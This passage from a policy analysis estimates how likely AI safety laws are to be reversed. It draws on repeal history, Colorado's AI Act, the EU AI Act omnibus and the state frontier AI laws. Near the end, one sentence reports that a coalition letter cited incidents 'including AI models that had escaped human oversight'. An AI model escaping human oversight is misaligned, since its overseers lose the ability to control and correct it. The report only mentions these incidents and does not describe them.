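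SoRelle (2025) praised *Countermobilization* in a review but questioned its broad definition of backlash, which includes patients angry about their insurance and interest groups protecting their income. Older theories of politics already explain these cases. SoRelle suggested limiting the term to reactions against a loss of status, as when conservatives in North Carolina fought protections for transgender people that did not directly harm them. Under that definition, an AI company lobbying against the cost of safety audits would count as ordinary interest-group politics rather than backlash.

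The criticism matters for forecasting because, if nearly any organized opposition counts as backlash, then backlash cannot help predict which contested laws will be reversed. Patashnik himself notes that backlash does not always end in reversal.

### Three reasons repeal is hard

In a 2025 essay, Ragusa gives three reasons why new majorities repeal few of the many laws they promise to repeal.

One reason laws are hard to repeal is that a repeal leaves little room to bargain. The sponsors of a new safety law can win over a reluctant senator with a later start date, a smaller fine or a grant for the senator's state. In a repeal vote, lawmakers choose between keeping the law and returning to the situation before it passed. Sponsors can't change those terms to gain votes without turning the bill into something other than a repeal.

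A law also creates groups with an interest in keeping it. Companies and individuals who receive a benefit will fight harder to keep it than taxpayers will fight to save the small amount it costs each of them. Ragusa's argument fits subsidies and social programs much better than it fits regulation. A safety rule usually puts its costs on a few firms and spreads its benefits across the public, so repeal would give those firms a large gain while each member of the public would lose little.

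Finally, the party that passed a law will defend it as part of its record, even if the law works badly, because a repeal would give the other party a victory. The filibuster and other obstacles to passing any bill also make repeal harder.

### The prediction about the Inflation Reduction Act

Ragusa applied this reasoning to the Inflation Reduction Act and made a favorable forecast for its survival, although President Trump had promised to end its subsidies. He did not consider the law entrenched because it was only about two years old. But powerful companies stood to lose money if it were repealed, Republicans disagreed about industrial subsidies, and many represented districts that benefited. In 2024, 18 House Republicans had asked their leaders not to repeal the energy credits prematurely.

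*Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act’s clean energy subsidies* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025) identified 32 House Republicans who might oppose full repeal. Investment in solar manufacturing had also grown from $890 million to $10 billion in two years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress’s “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shrink Renewable Energy Investments*.

The cuts that Congress made in July 2025 varied widely by technology. The Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) describes the changes to electricity and manufacturing, and its second part covers vehicles, buildings and fuels:

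| Subsidy | What the 2025 budget act did |
|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | Ended for vehicles acquired after September 30, 2025 |
| Home solar panels and heat pumps | Ended after December 31, 2025 |
| New wind and solar plants | Limited to those that start construction before July 5, 2026, or produce power before 2028 |
| Other new zero-emission power plants | Kept in full if construction starts before 2033 |
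| Existing nuclear plants | Kept, with limits on foreign ties |
| Clean-energy parts manufacturing | Narrowed, cutting the expected cost by about half |
| Carbon capture | Kept, and raised by about 40% for carbon that companies reuse |
| Clean fuels | Extended by two years, with a lower maximum for aviation fuel |

The American Action Forum's *Evaluating the OBBBA's Energy Provisions* estimates that the changes will save the government about $499 billion from 2025 to 2034. Mihan and Fankhauser put the total value of the tax incentives at up to $730 billion over ten years, so Congress removed roughly two-thirds of it, though the two estimates may cover different years. Spending is an imperfect measure of a climate law's effect, and wind and solar plants that started construction before 2025 keep their older credits. On balance, the energy credits count as reversed, but only narrowly.

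Ragusa's prediction about formal repeal was correct, and he warned that Congress can effectively repeal a law by amending it or withdrawing its funding. But a funder who relied on the prediction to judge whether the subsidies would continue would still have been misled. In the same essay, he expected only "modest tweaks" to the Affordable Care Act, but the Medicaid cuts in the 2025 budget act were much larger.

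The way Congress made the cuts helps explain the result. Republicans put the cuts in a large tax and spending bill, so leaders could trade them for other things members wanted. They could also treat each credit separately, ending support for electric cars while protecting nuclear power. Budget reconciliation let them avoid a filibuster, as it had when they ended the insurance penalty in 2017. The obstacles Ragusa described are strongest for a standalone repeal bill.

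### Why the beneficiaries did not save the credits

Fourteen of the 18 Republicans who had defended the credits were still in Congress, and all 14 voted for the House bill, according to Nordhaus's *After the Green Vortex*. Nordhaus, a longtime critic of Democratic climate strategy, argued that party loyalty, a tax deduction and concerns about Medicaid mattered more to them than energy projects in their districts.

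The beneficiaries won some concessions. An early House proposal would have required projects to start construction within 60 days of the act, and the final version gave wind and solar developers a year, according to the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a think tank that opposes the subsidies. But this was a small gain, given that the program's supporters had designed it to build a political constituency.

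Two research teams looked for that constituency among voters. In the Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up*, Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd compared counties that received clean-energy factories under Biden with similar counties that did not. They found no sign that the factories increased the Democratic vote in the 2024 presidential election.

Their interviews at two Ford battery projects, in Michigan and Kentucky, suggest why. Local leaders welcomed the jobs but mostly credited state money, and many believed the plants would go ahead without federal incentives. Union leaders in construction and electrical work did connect the plants to the federal incentives. Most of the future factory workers had not yet been hired and did not necessarily live nearby, so they could not organize to defend the law. Opponents of the Michigan project already lived there, and in 2024 they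 helped defeat three local officials who had supported it.

Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026) surveyed more than 5,000 people in 2024 for *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*. People who lived closer to a project were more likely to know about it but no more likely to credit Biden. DeSmith reports in *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks* that, overall, 49% said their governor was at least partly responsible and 41% said Biden was.

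Claiming more credit might not have helped. In Heatmap's *A New Theory About Why Biden’s Big Climate Law Failed*, Gazmararian warned that attaching Biden's name to projects could have turned Republican communities against them. He thought unions and civic groups could have explained the federal role more safely. The survey cannot test that idea because it measured whom people credited, not how lawmakers would have voted if their constituents had known more.

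Some supporters think the law needed more time. In *When Ideology Trumps Economic Interests* (Social Europe, 2025), the economist Dani Rodrik quotes one who believed that another four years of factory investment would have made the subsidies much harder to remove. Rodrik disagrees, arguing that many Republicans put ideology, or fear of Trump, ahead of their districts' economic interests. Bergquist and Shepherd also doubt that an earlier start would have changed much, because both battery projects depended on state efforts that began long before the law. Ford announced the Kentucky plant in 2021, a year before the act passed.

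The type of benefit probably mattered as well, because a one-time payment can reach many people without giving them a reason to defend the program later. Nearly 488,000 people received the credit for new electric cars in 2023, averaging about $6,700 each. Those who had already bought a car lost nothing when the credit ended, whereas someone covered by the Medicaid expansion would lose coverage if Congress repealed it.

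The episode also shows that forecasts based on backlash can fail. In January 2024, Patashnik said that the act had avoided a large public reaction because it offered subsidies instead of imposing costs. He was right about the reaction, but Congress cut the subsidies anyway.

The CHIPS Act, the semiconductor law of the same year, is a useful comparison because Trump had attacked it too. Nordhaus reports that it survived the 2025 budget fight largely intact, and attributes this to the Republican votes it received when it passed. That is plausible, but the law also had support from Republicans who saw domestic chip production as a national security issue, so those votes may not explain the difference.

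### Five features compared

The table below compares 18 laws, rules and groups of similar measures from the preceding cases. A visible cost is one that ordinary people paid or a freedom they gave up. Organized beneficiaries are groups that gained money, coverage or legal rights and worked to keep them. Party support refers to the original vote, and "in effect" shows whether the measure was in effect at the time of the main attempt to undo it. The last column shows whether a narrower change could have met the opponents' main complaint. A dash means the feature did not apply, varied between places or is too unclear to code.

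| Measure | Outcome | Visible cost | Organized beneficiaries | Both parties | In effect | Narrower change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's carbon price | Reversed | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Four Canadian carbon prices on household fuel | Reversed | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Prohibition | Reversed | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act | Reversed | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No |
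| Helmet laws in 29 states | Reversed | Yes | No | — | Yes | Yes |
| Cook County soda tax | Reversed | Yes | No | — | Yes | No |
| Seat-belt interlock | Reversed | Yes | No | — | Yes | No |
| New Zealand tobacco law | Reversed | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Inflation Reduction Act energy credits | Reversed | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Affordable Care Act | Weakened | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
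| Dodd–Frank | Weakened | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU due-diligence directive | Weakened | No | No | — | No | Yes |
| Canada's industrial carbon price | Weakened | No | — | No | Yes | Yes |
| Taft–Hartley section 14(b) | Intact | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| California's carbon market | Intact | Yes | — | — | No | No |
| Washington's carbon market | Intact | Yes | — | No | Yes | No |
| Seven other local soda taxes | Intact | Yes | — | — | Yes | No |
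| CHIPS Act | Intact | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | — |

Of the factors in the table, a visible cost is the most closely associated with reversal. Opponents reversed eight of the 12 measures with a visible cost and one of the six without. But famous repeals are overrepresented in the table. Adding the 11 national carbon taxes on transport fuel that have lasted since at least 2014 would lower the first figure to eight of 23. Measures without a visible cost can also be reversed. The Federal Communications Commission, for example, repealed net neutrality rules that charged households nothing.

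Measures also seem more likely to survive when they have organized beneficiaries. One of the four measures that clearly had them was reversed, compared with eight of the ten that clearly did not. This comparison is weaker than it looks because it leaves out three of the five survivors, which are not classified either way. If none of those three had organized beneficiaries, the reversal rate for measures without them would be eight in 13.

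Opponents reversed half of the measures that had support from both parties (two of four) and half of those that did not (four of eight). Prohibition and the Medicare act both passed with votes from both parties, and many lawmakers in both parties later abandoned them. Such support may still protect a law when the government changes, which was the danger for the CHIPS Act, but not when the law becomes unpopular with everyone.

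Whether a law had taken effect is no better a predictor of its fate. Of the three laws that had not taken effect, one was reversed, one was weakened and one survived. Taking effect may matter more for individual provisions, since most of the provisions Congress removed from the Affordable Care Act had never taken effect. That would be strong evidence only if most of the surviving provisions were already in effect when Congress chose which ones to remove.

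Whether a law has a part that a government could cut to satisfy many opponents seems to affect how the law is undone more than whether it is undone. All four weakened laws had such a part, such as Dodd–Frank's rules for mid-sized banks. Of the 11 measures without one, seven were reversed and four stayed intact. But identifying these parts is partly circular, because it is easier to see that a compromise was possible after lawmakers have made one.

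The table has too few cases to establish what causes a law to be reversed. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, which is more than the number of rows in the table. The features also overlap. Eight of the nine reversed measures had both a visible cost and no organized beneficiaries, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more. The table also omits other influences, including news coverage, which Freitas-Groff linked to lower persistence, and the return of a united party after years out of power, which Ragusa and Birkhead found very important. In the concluding chapter of Landy and Levin's book, Peter Schuck found that each of the book's market reforms had a "stubborn singularity" that general formulas could not capture. The same may be true of these laws. A forecaster should therefore use the five features only to adjust a base rate modestly.

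## What has happened to AI laws so far?

Governments have reversed three of seven prominent AI measures adopted since 2023: Colorado's AI Act, a US executive order on AI and a US rule on chip exports. The EU has weakened its AI Act, mainly by postponing parts of it. Three state laws on frontier AI are still intact, but California's has been in force for less than a year, and New York's and Illinois's do not take effect until January 2027.

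### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in May 2024, four weeks after its introduction. The law, Senate Bill 205, dealt with discrimination rather than the catastrophic accidents that worry the sponsors of frontier AI laws. It covered AI tools that made, or were a substantial factor in, decisions about things like jobs, loans, housing and health care. For example, a hiring tool might reject more applicants from one ethnic group than another even though nobody designed it to.

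Developers of these tools and the businesses that used them, called deployers, had to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the steps that would count as evidence of reasonable care. For example, deployers had to run a risk-management program, assess each tool's likely impact and review it every year. The bill passed the House by 41 votes to 22 and the Senate by 28 to 7, and its duties were to start on February 1, 2026.

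The law had few committed defenders in the state government. Almost immediately after signing it, Governor Jared Polis joined its main sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, and Attorney General Phil Weiser in a letter promising to change it. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that they cited the tech industry's concerns. All three are Democrats, and Weiser's office was responsible for enforcing the law.

Lawmakers could not agree on a revision in their regular 2025 session, so Polis called them back in August. Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect*, a law firm's summary, attributes the special session to industry lobbying and to costs for businesses and the state. The state's budget director expected the law to cost the state government alone $2.5 million to $5 million a year. Negotiations failed again, and the legislature only delayed the law's start to June 30,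 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* (2025).

### The lawsuit and the replacement

Polis then set up a working group on the advice of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. Its members came from business, labor and consumer groups, and it held some meetings in private. In March 2026 it published a draft that replaced most of the 2024 act with disclosure requirements.

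On April 9, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block the original act. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), xAI argued that the act violated free speech, burdened commerce between states, was too vague and denied people equal protection of the law. The federal government joined the suit on the equal protection claim. In its press release, the Justice Department objected that the act required companies to prevent unintentional differences between groups but exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

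Weiser joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the case because the legislature might soon replace the act. A magistrate judge agreed on April 27. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that under the order, the state could not penalize violations until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The opponents had therefore paused enforcement without winning any of their constitutional arguments.

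The legislature passed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 12, less than two weeks after its introduction. The votes were 57–6 in the House and 34–1 in the Senate. Polis signed it on May 14, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). He had signed the original, which never took effect, nearly two years earlier.

Rodriguez sponsored both bills. In Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026), he blamed spending by technology companies and the Trump administration's opposition to AI regulation for the repeal. Both probably mattered, but Polis had wanted changes from the day he signed the act, long before the lawsuit. Democrats controlled Colorado's government throughout, so the party that introduced the policy also repealed it, as happened with Canada's fuel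 charge.

### What Colorado dropped and kept

The text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* shows that the legislature removed the duties to prevent discrimination and kept most of the duties to inform people about a decision:

| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Run a risk-management program | Deployers | Dropped |
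| Assess each tool's impact and review it every year | Deployers | Dropped |
| Publish a summary of the tools and how the business manages their risks | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Give deployers information about a tool's uses and limits | Developers | Kept |
| Tell people that a tool will help make a decision about them | Deployers | Kept, but a public notice is enough |
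| Explain the tool's role after an unfavorable decision | Deployers | Kept, with a 30-day deadline |
| Let people correct wrong personal data | Deployers | Kept |
| Let people appeal to a human | Deployers, if technically feasible | Kept, if "commercially reasonable" |

Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, as with the old one. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a business 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the business broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The working group had proposed up to 90 days, with no end date for the requirement. The legislature gave the attorney general's office $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one full-time employee's time. The law contains a safety clause, so its critics cannot force a veto referendum.

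*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, treats the change as a retreat. It points out that the amended law drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general, and exempts many of the industries likely to use these tools. Rodriguez told a committee more bluntly that the bill had "no testing, no requirements".

Others see the new law as a refinement. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) summarizes an analysis by the law firm Mintz, which found that the new law covers more technology than the old one. It applies to any tool whose output "materially influences" a decision, even if a human makes the final choice. Businesses of every size must comply. A coalition of labor and consumer groups also welcomed the bill. Existing law still bans discrimination, and the new act lets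 courts divide liability between a developer and a deployer and voids contracts that would shift it from one to the other.

Mintz is right about the law's reach, but the 2024 act was mainly meant to make companies look for discrimination before it harmed anyone. The new law mostly helps people after a decision has gone against them, and many will not know the tool treated their group differently. On balance, Colorado weakened its law enough to count as a reversal, though a forecaster who gave more weight to the liability rules could reasonably disagree.

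Businesses are still trying to soften what remains. The attorney general's office published draft rules in October 2026 and kept the start date of January 1, 2027. It promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. The US Chamber of Commerce replied that this promise was not binding. It asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties taking effect, or else a grace period or staged deadlines (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Technology and banking groups also complained about the timetable, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. As of November 20, the law was still due to start on time (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

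### Three frontier AI laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for developers of the most capable AI models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the laws and finds that all three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a document explaining how a developer tests for and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

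| Law | Signed | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | September 29, 2025 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, protect whistleblowers | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act | December 2025 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state | January 1, 2027 |
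| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | July 6, 2026 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

The start dates for California and New York come from KPMG (2026), and the two Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

In California and New York, opponents had the most success before the laws were final. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. The next year, the bill's author, Scott Wiener, introduced a less strict bill, SB 53, which the Carnegie Endowment described in July 2025 as a set of transparency requirements and whistleblower protections. At that time, the bill also required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement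 before passing the bill.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill only after its sponsors accepted a rewrite based largely on California's law. The rewrite dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

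New York's law is hard to code because the legislature greatly weakened it within months of enactment, but under an agreement made before the governor signed it. Hochul signed the original text in December 2025, and the legislature passed the agreed changes in 2026. She would not have signed without the agreement, so the stronger version never had a realistic chance of taking effect. It is therefore better to treat the changes as dilution before enactment and code the law as intact.

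Illinois took most of its law from California and New York, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but added the audits that California had removed. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. The bill passed the House unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

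Dilution matters to a funder because it lowers the value of a law, separately from the risk of reversal. A campaign that values its bill as first drafted, and discounts only for the risk of reversal, will overestimate what it achieved. The estimate should start from the text that becomes law, which in New York is a disclosure law with modest fines rather than a ban on dangerous releases.

Of the three laws, only California's has duties already in force, and officials are still deciding how to apply it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance well beyond California. Other states may pass similar laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

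That consensus could give developers less reason to fight each further law, because a company that has written a framework for California can use much of it in New York and Illinois at little extra cost. It could also make it easier for Congress to replace all three laws with a single national standard, since they do much the same thing.

### The 2023 executive order and the chip rule

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. Among other things, it used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models report their training plans and safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule for these reports but never finished it.

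Some of the work done under the order survived. Agencies had already published technical guidance on AI risks, and a government institute for testing models, announced the same week as the order, continued under a new name. The order still counts as fully repealed, since nothing binding replaced the reporting requirement.

The other federal reversal was faster. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a rule on the "diffusion" of AI technology. It sorted countries into three groups and limited how many advanced AI chips most of them could buy. It also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone would need them to copy the model. The chipmaker Nvidia and several governments whose countries faced limits attacked the rule.

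Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the diffusion rule. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, so its main requirements never took effect. Older controls on chip sales to China stayed in place, but nothing replaced the worldwide limits, so this rule also counts as fully repealed. It was partly meant to protect powerful models from theft, but it was mainly a trade and national security measure, so its repeal is weak evidence about whether a safety statute would survive.

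### What the EU changed

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, with different parts starting at different times. On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed amending it through an omnibus, the tool it had used against the due-diligence directive. The final amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). That was six days before many of the act's duties for "high-risk" AI were due to begin.

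High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, education, credit decisions and policing, so this part of the act resembles Colorado's law more than California's. It also covers AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The omnibus delayed the rules for stand-alone systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). It delayed the rules for AI inside products by a year, to August 2, 2028 (Leaseurope, 2026).

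The omnibus lightened requirements for some businesses but strengthened other parts of the AI Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the omnibus gave a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises the most capable models. It also added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The bans took effect on December 2, 2026, according to AKOS (2026), Slovenia's communications regulator.

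The part of the act closest to a frontier AI law applies to general-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful ones have had to assess and reduce serious risks, report major incidents and protect their models from theft. The omnibus left those duties in place.

The act as a whole therefore counts as weakened. If a stand-alone rule's benefits were equal each year, a 16-month delay would make it lose about 13% of its value over ten years, so it would keep most of its effect. The risk is another delay. Colorado also began with a postponement, and opponents of the EU's high-risk rules now have until December 2027 to ask for more.

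### Attempts to override state laws

Congress has come close to overriding state AI laws once. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The moratorium would have suspended Colorado's act and blocked the frontier AI laws that followed. Forty state attorneys general opposed it, including Colorado's, Phil Weiser, while Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, supported it, according to EPIC.

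The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. The vote followed weeks of intense debate, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The margin probably overstates the opposition, because many senators who favored some limit on state laws voted for removal once it was clear the moratorium would fail. Supporters tried to add a similar measure to the annual defense bill later that year and failed again.

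Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025, against what he considered excessive state regulation of AI. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so he used this one to pressure states. He created a Justice Department task force to sue them, told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. The Colorado case appears to have been the federal government's first attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law, according to Proskauer (2026).

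The order also called for a federal statute to replace state rules, and the White House published a National AI Legislative Framework in March 2026. *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026) describes the framework and the lawsuit as parts of the same policy. But by June, Congress had stalled on AI regulation (Levy, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026).

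Federal pressure did not stop the states from legislating, but it may have influenced what they passed. Levy found that lawmakers had replaced some broad bills, including ones that made developers responsible for bias, with narrower ones. Governors had vetoed or blocked several of the earlier bills, so federal pressure was not the only cause. In December, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, still described state regulation as expanding and found interest in both parties (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*).

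Congress had not overridden any of these laws by early December 2026. Democrats are preparing to take control in January, which makes another Republican moratorium unlikely before 2029. A compromise in which Congress sets national safety duties and bars states from adding their own is more plausible. If the national duties matched California's, the state law would count as overridden even though developers kept doing much the same things. A funder would therefore need to read the federal text before concluding that the state laws had lost their value.

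### The record so far

| Measure | Subject | Adopted | Position in December 2026 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI | Frontier safety and general AI policy | October 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | Fully repealed |
| Colorado's AI Act | Discrimination | May 2024 | Replaced in May 2026 before it took effect | Weakened enough to count as reversed |
| EU AI Act | High-risk uses and general-purpose models | In force August 2024 | High-risk duties postponed, duties for general-purpose models in force | Weakened |
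| US diffusion rule | Chip exports and model weights | January 2025 | Withdrawn in May 2025 | Fully repealed |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier safety | September 2025 | In force | Intact |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier safety | December 2025 | Starts in January 2027 | Intact |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier safety | July 2026 | Starts in January 2027 | Intact |

Three of the seven measures were reversed, but the rate differed greatly by type of measure. Both federal executive actions were reversed within months of a change of president. Of the five statutes, only Colorado's, which dealt with discrimination, was reversed. None of the three frontier AI laws has been. Two of the coding decisions were close. The total would fall to two if Colorado's law counted only as weakened, and rise to four if New York's rewrite counted as a reversal after enactment.

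The seven measures are also the best known, several of them because opponents attacked them. The Institute for Family Studies counted 276 state bills related to AI that had become law. A reversal rate based on all 276 would be close to zero, but many of them, such as budgets that pay for AI research, had no organized opponents.

The three frontier AI laws are too new for their survival to be much evidence of how often such laws are reversed. They have existed for a combined 2.6 years or so, counting from the day each governor signed. Even if such laws had a 20% chance of reversal each year, there would be a 56% chance that none of the three would have been reversed by now.

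Their start dates are another reason for caution. Colorado's act, the diffusion rule and the EU's high-risk rules all changed before their main duties began. The main duties in New York's law don't begin until January 2027, and Illinois's audit requirement doesn't begin until January 2028.

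## What reversal rate do these cases suggest for AI safety laws?

If a US state passes a frontier AI law, the chance of reversal within ten years is perhaps 40%. For a federal statute it is about 25%, and for an executive order about 70%. These figures are judgments, because no past group of laws closely resembles AI safety laws and the most similar groups contain only a few cases. A funder can expect to lose less of a law's value than these figures suggest, because most reversed laws do some good first.

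### The reference classes

The table lists the classes from the earlier sections for which someone has counted cases. A large sample is not necessarily relevant. For example, Ballotpedia's *Of 25 veto referendums* covers 530 laws, but opponents had already put every one of them on the ballot.

| Reference class | Cases at risk | Fully repealed | Weakened or overridden | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
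| Federal programs followed by Berry, Burden and Howell | 2,059 | About 1% a year | 3–4% a year restructured, in the first decade | 1971–2003 |
| Federal agencies followed by Lewis | 426 | 251 | Not counted | 1946–97 |
| State policies that voters narrowly approved | Part of a set of over 800 | Just over 20% after a century | Not counted | Since 1900 |
| Major acts of Congress listed by Ragusa and Birkhead | Unknown | 89 major repeals, many of them partial | Not counted | 1877–2012 |
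| Domestic repeal drives chosen by Mayhew and Yan | 3 | 1 | 1 | Since 1900 |
| State laws put to a veto referendum | 530 | 344 | Not possible | 1906–2025 |
| Federal rules open to a disapproval vote | Over 109,000 | 42 | Not possible | 1996–2025 |
| Executive orders, without ceremonial ones | Most of nearly 6,500 | 26% | Not counted | Up to January 2021 |
| All carbon prices | 100 | 13, including 5 replacements | Not counted | About 950 price-years |
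| Carbon prices with a known repeal campaign | 8 | 5 | 1 | About 55 price-years |
| State helmet laws | 47 at the start | 7 repeals | 31 repeals for some riders only | 1976–2025 |
| Local soda taxes | 8 | 1 | 0 | About 60 tax-years |
| Prominent AI measures | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2023–26 |

Adding these rows together would not give a meaningful reversal rate. The federal rules outnumber all the other cases by more than ten to one, so the result would mostly reflect routine regulations that nobody opposed. The rows also count different events over different periods.

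The most relevant rows are the soda taxes, the contested carbon prices and the helmet laws, because all of these measures had organized opponents. These rows also have some of the fewest cases, and their results differ. Opponents defeated one in eight soda taxes but five in eight contested carbon prices. Only six of the 13 classes include a count of weakened laws, although weakening is probably the most common way for a safety law to lose its effect.

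### What a handful of cases can show

One repeal in three drives is a rate of 33%, but nobody should treat that figure as precise. A simple correction for small samples is to estimate the rate as

(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

where *k* is the number of reversals and *n* is the number of cases. The rule adds one imaginary reversal and one imaginary survival to the record. For the three repeal drives it gives (1 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 40%. It also prevents a forecaster from concluding that something is impossible because it hasn't happened yet.

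| Class | Reversed | Simple share | Share under the rule | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major repeal drives | 1 of 3 | 33% | 40% | 10–75% |
| Local soda taxes | 1 of 8 | 13% | 20% | 4–43% |
| Contested carbon prices | 5 of 8 | 63% | 60% | 35–83% |
| State frontier AI laws | 0 of 3 | 0% | 20% | 1–53% |
| Veto referendums | 344 of 530 | 65% | 65% | 61–68% |

The ranges assume that every rate was equally plausible before anyone looked at the cases, and that the cases are independent. The carbon price cases are not independent, because some of the Canadian ones ended together, so the range for that row should be wider.

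The rule cannot correct for a badly chosen sample. Mayhew and Yan picked the three fiercest repeal fights in more than a century, so the 40% describes laws that provoke a fight on that scale, which most laws never do. The rule also doesn't account for how long the laws have existed. The three frontier AI laws have existed for less than three years combined, so their 20% is not a ten-year estimate.

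### How AI safety laws differ from the older cases

Several features of AI safety laws should make them harder to reverse. In the earlier comparison, opponents reversed a much larger share of the measures that had a visible cost to ordinary people. A frontier AI law adds no charge to gasoline receipts or electricity bills. Opponents could still argue that it delays useful products, much as Virginia's governor presented a charge on power plants as a hidden tax, but people are less likely to notice a delay than a higher price.

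These laws also cover very few companies. The FRONTIER Act, a US House bill that would set duties for developers of advanced models, focuses on what one of its sponsors called a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). AI safety laws therefore have no equivalent of the motorcyclists who went to state capitols to fight helmet laws. But a few rich companies can coordinate easily, and each would gain a lot from repeal. The beverage industry, which is also concentrated, recruited convenience stores as allies, and AI developers could recruit startups and business customers in the same way.

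The companies might prefer a mild law to none. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a leaked federal bill that the AI developer Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that it could prevent stronger rules later. If other developers take a similar approach, full repeal becomes less likely and a weak replacement more likely.

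AI safety laws also have organized defenders, which is unusual for regulations whose benefits are spread across the public. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) joined Common Cause, Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and other organizations in a letter to Senate leaders. They asked for mandatory independent audits and urged Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards (ARI, 2026). These groups have no income at stake, so they may be less persistent than people defending a pension.

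The letter cited a series of incidents that summer, including AI models that had escaped human oversight. Another serious incident could make repeal politically impossible for years or lead lawmakers to replace a modest law with a stricter one. A long period without accidents would make repeal easier, because opponents could call the law unnecessary even if it had prevented the accidents.

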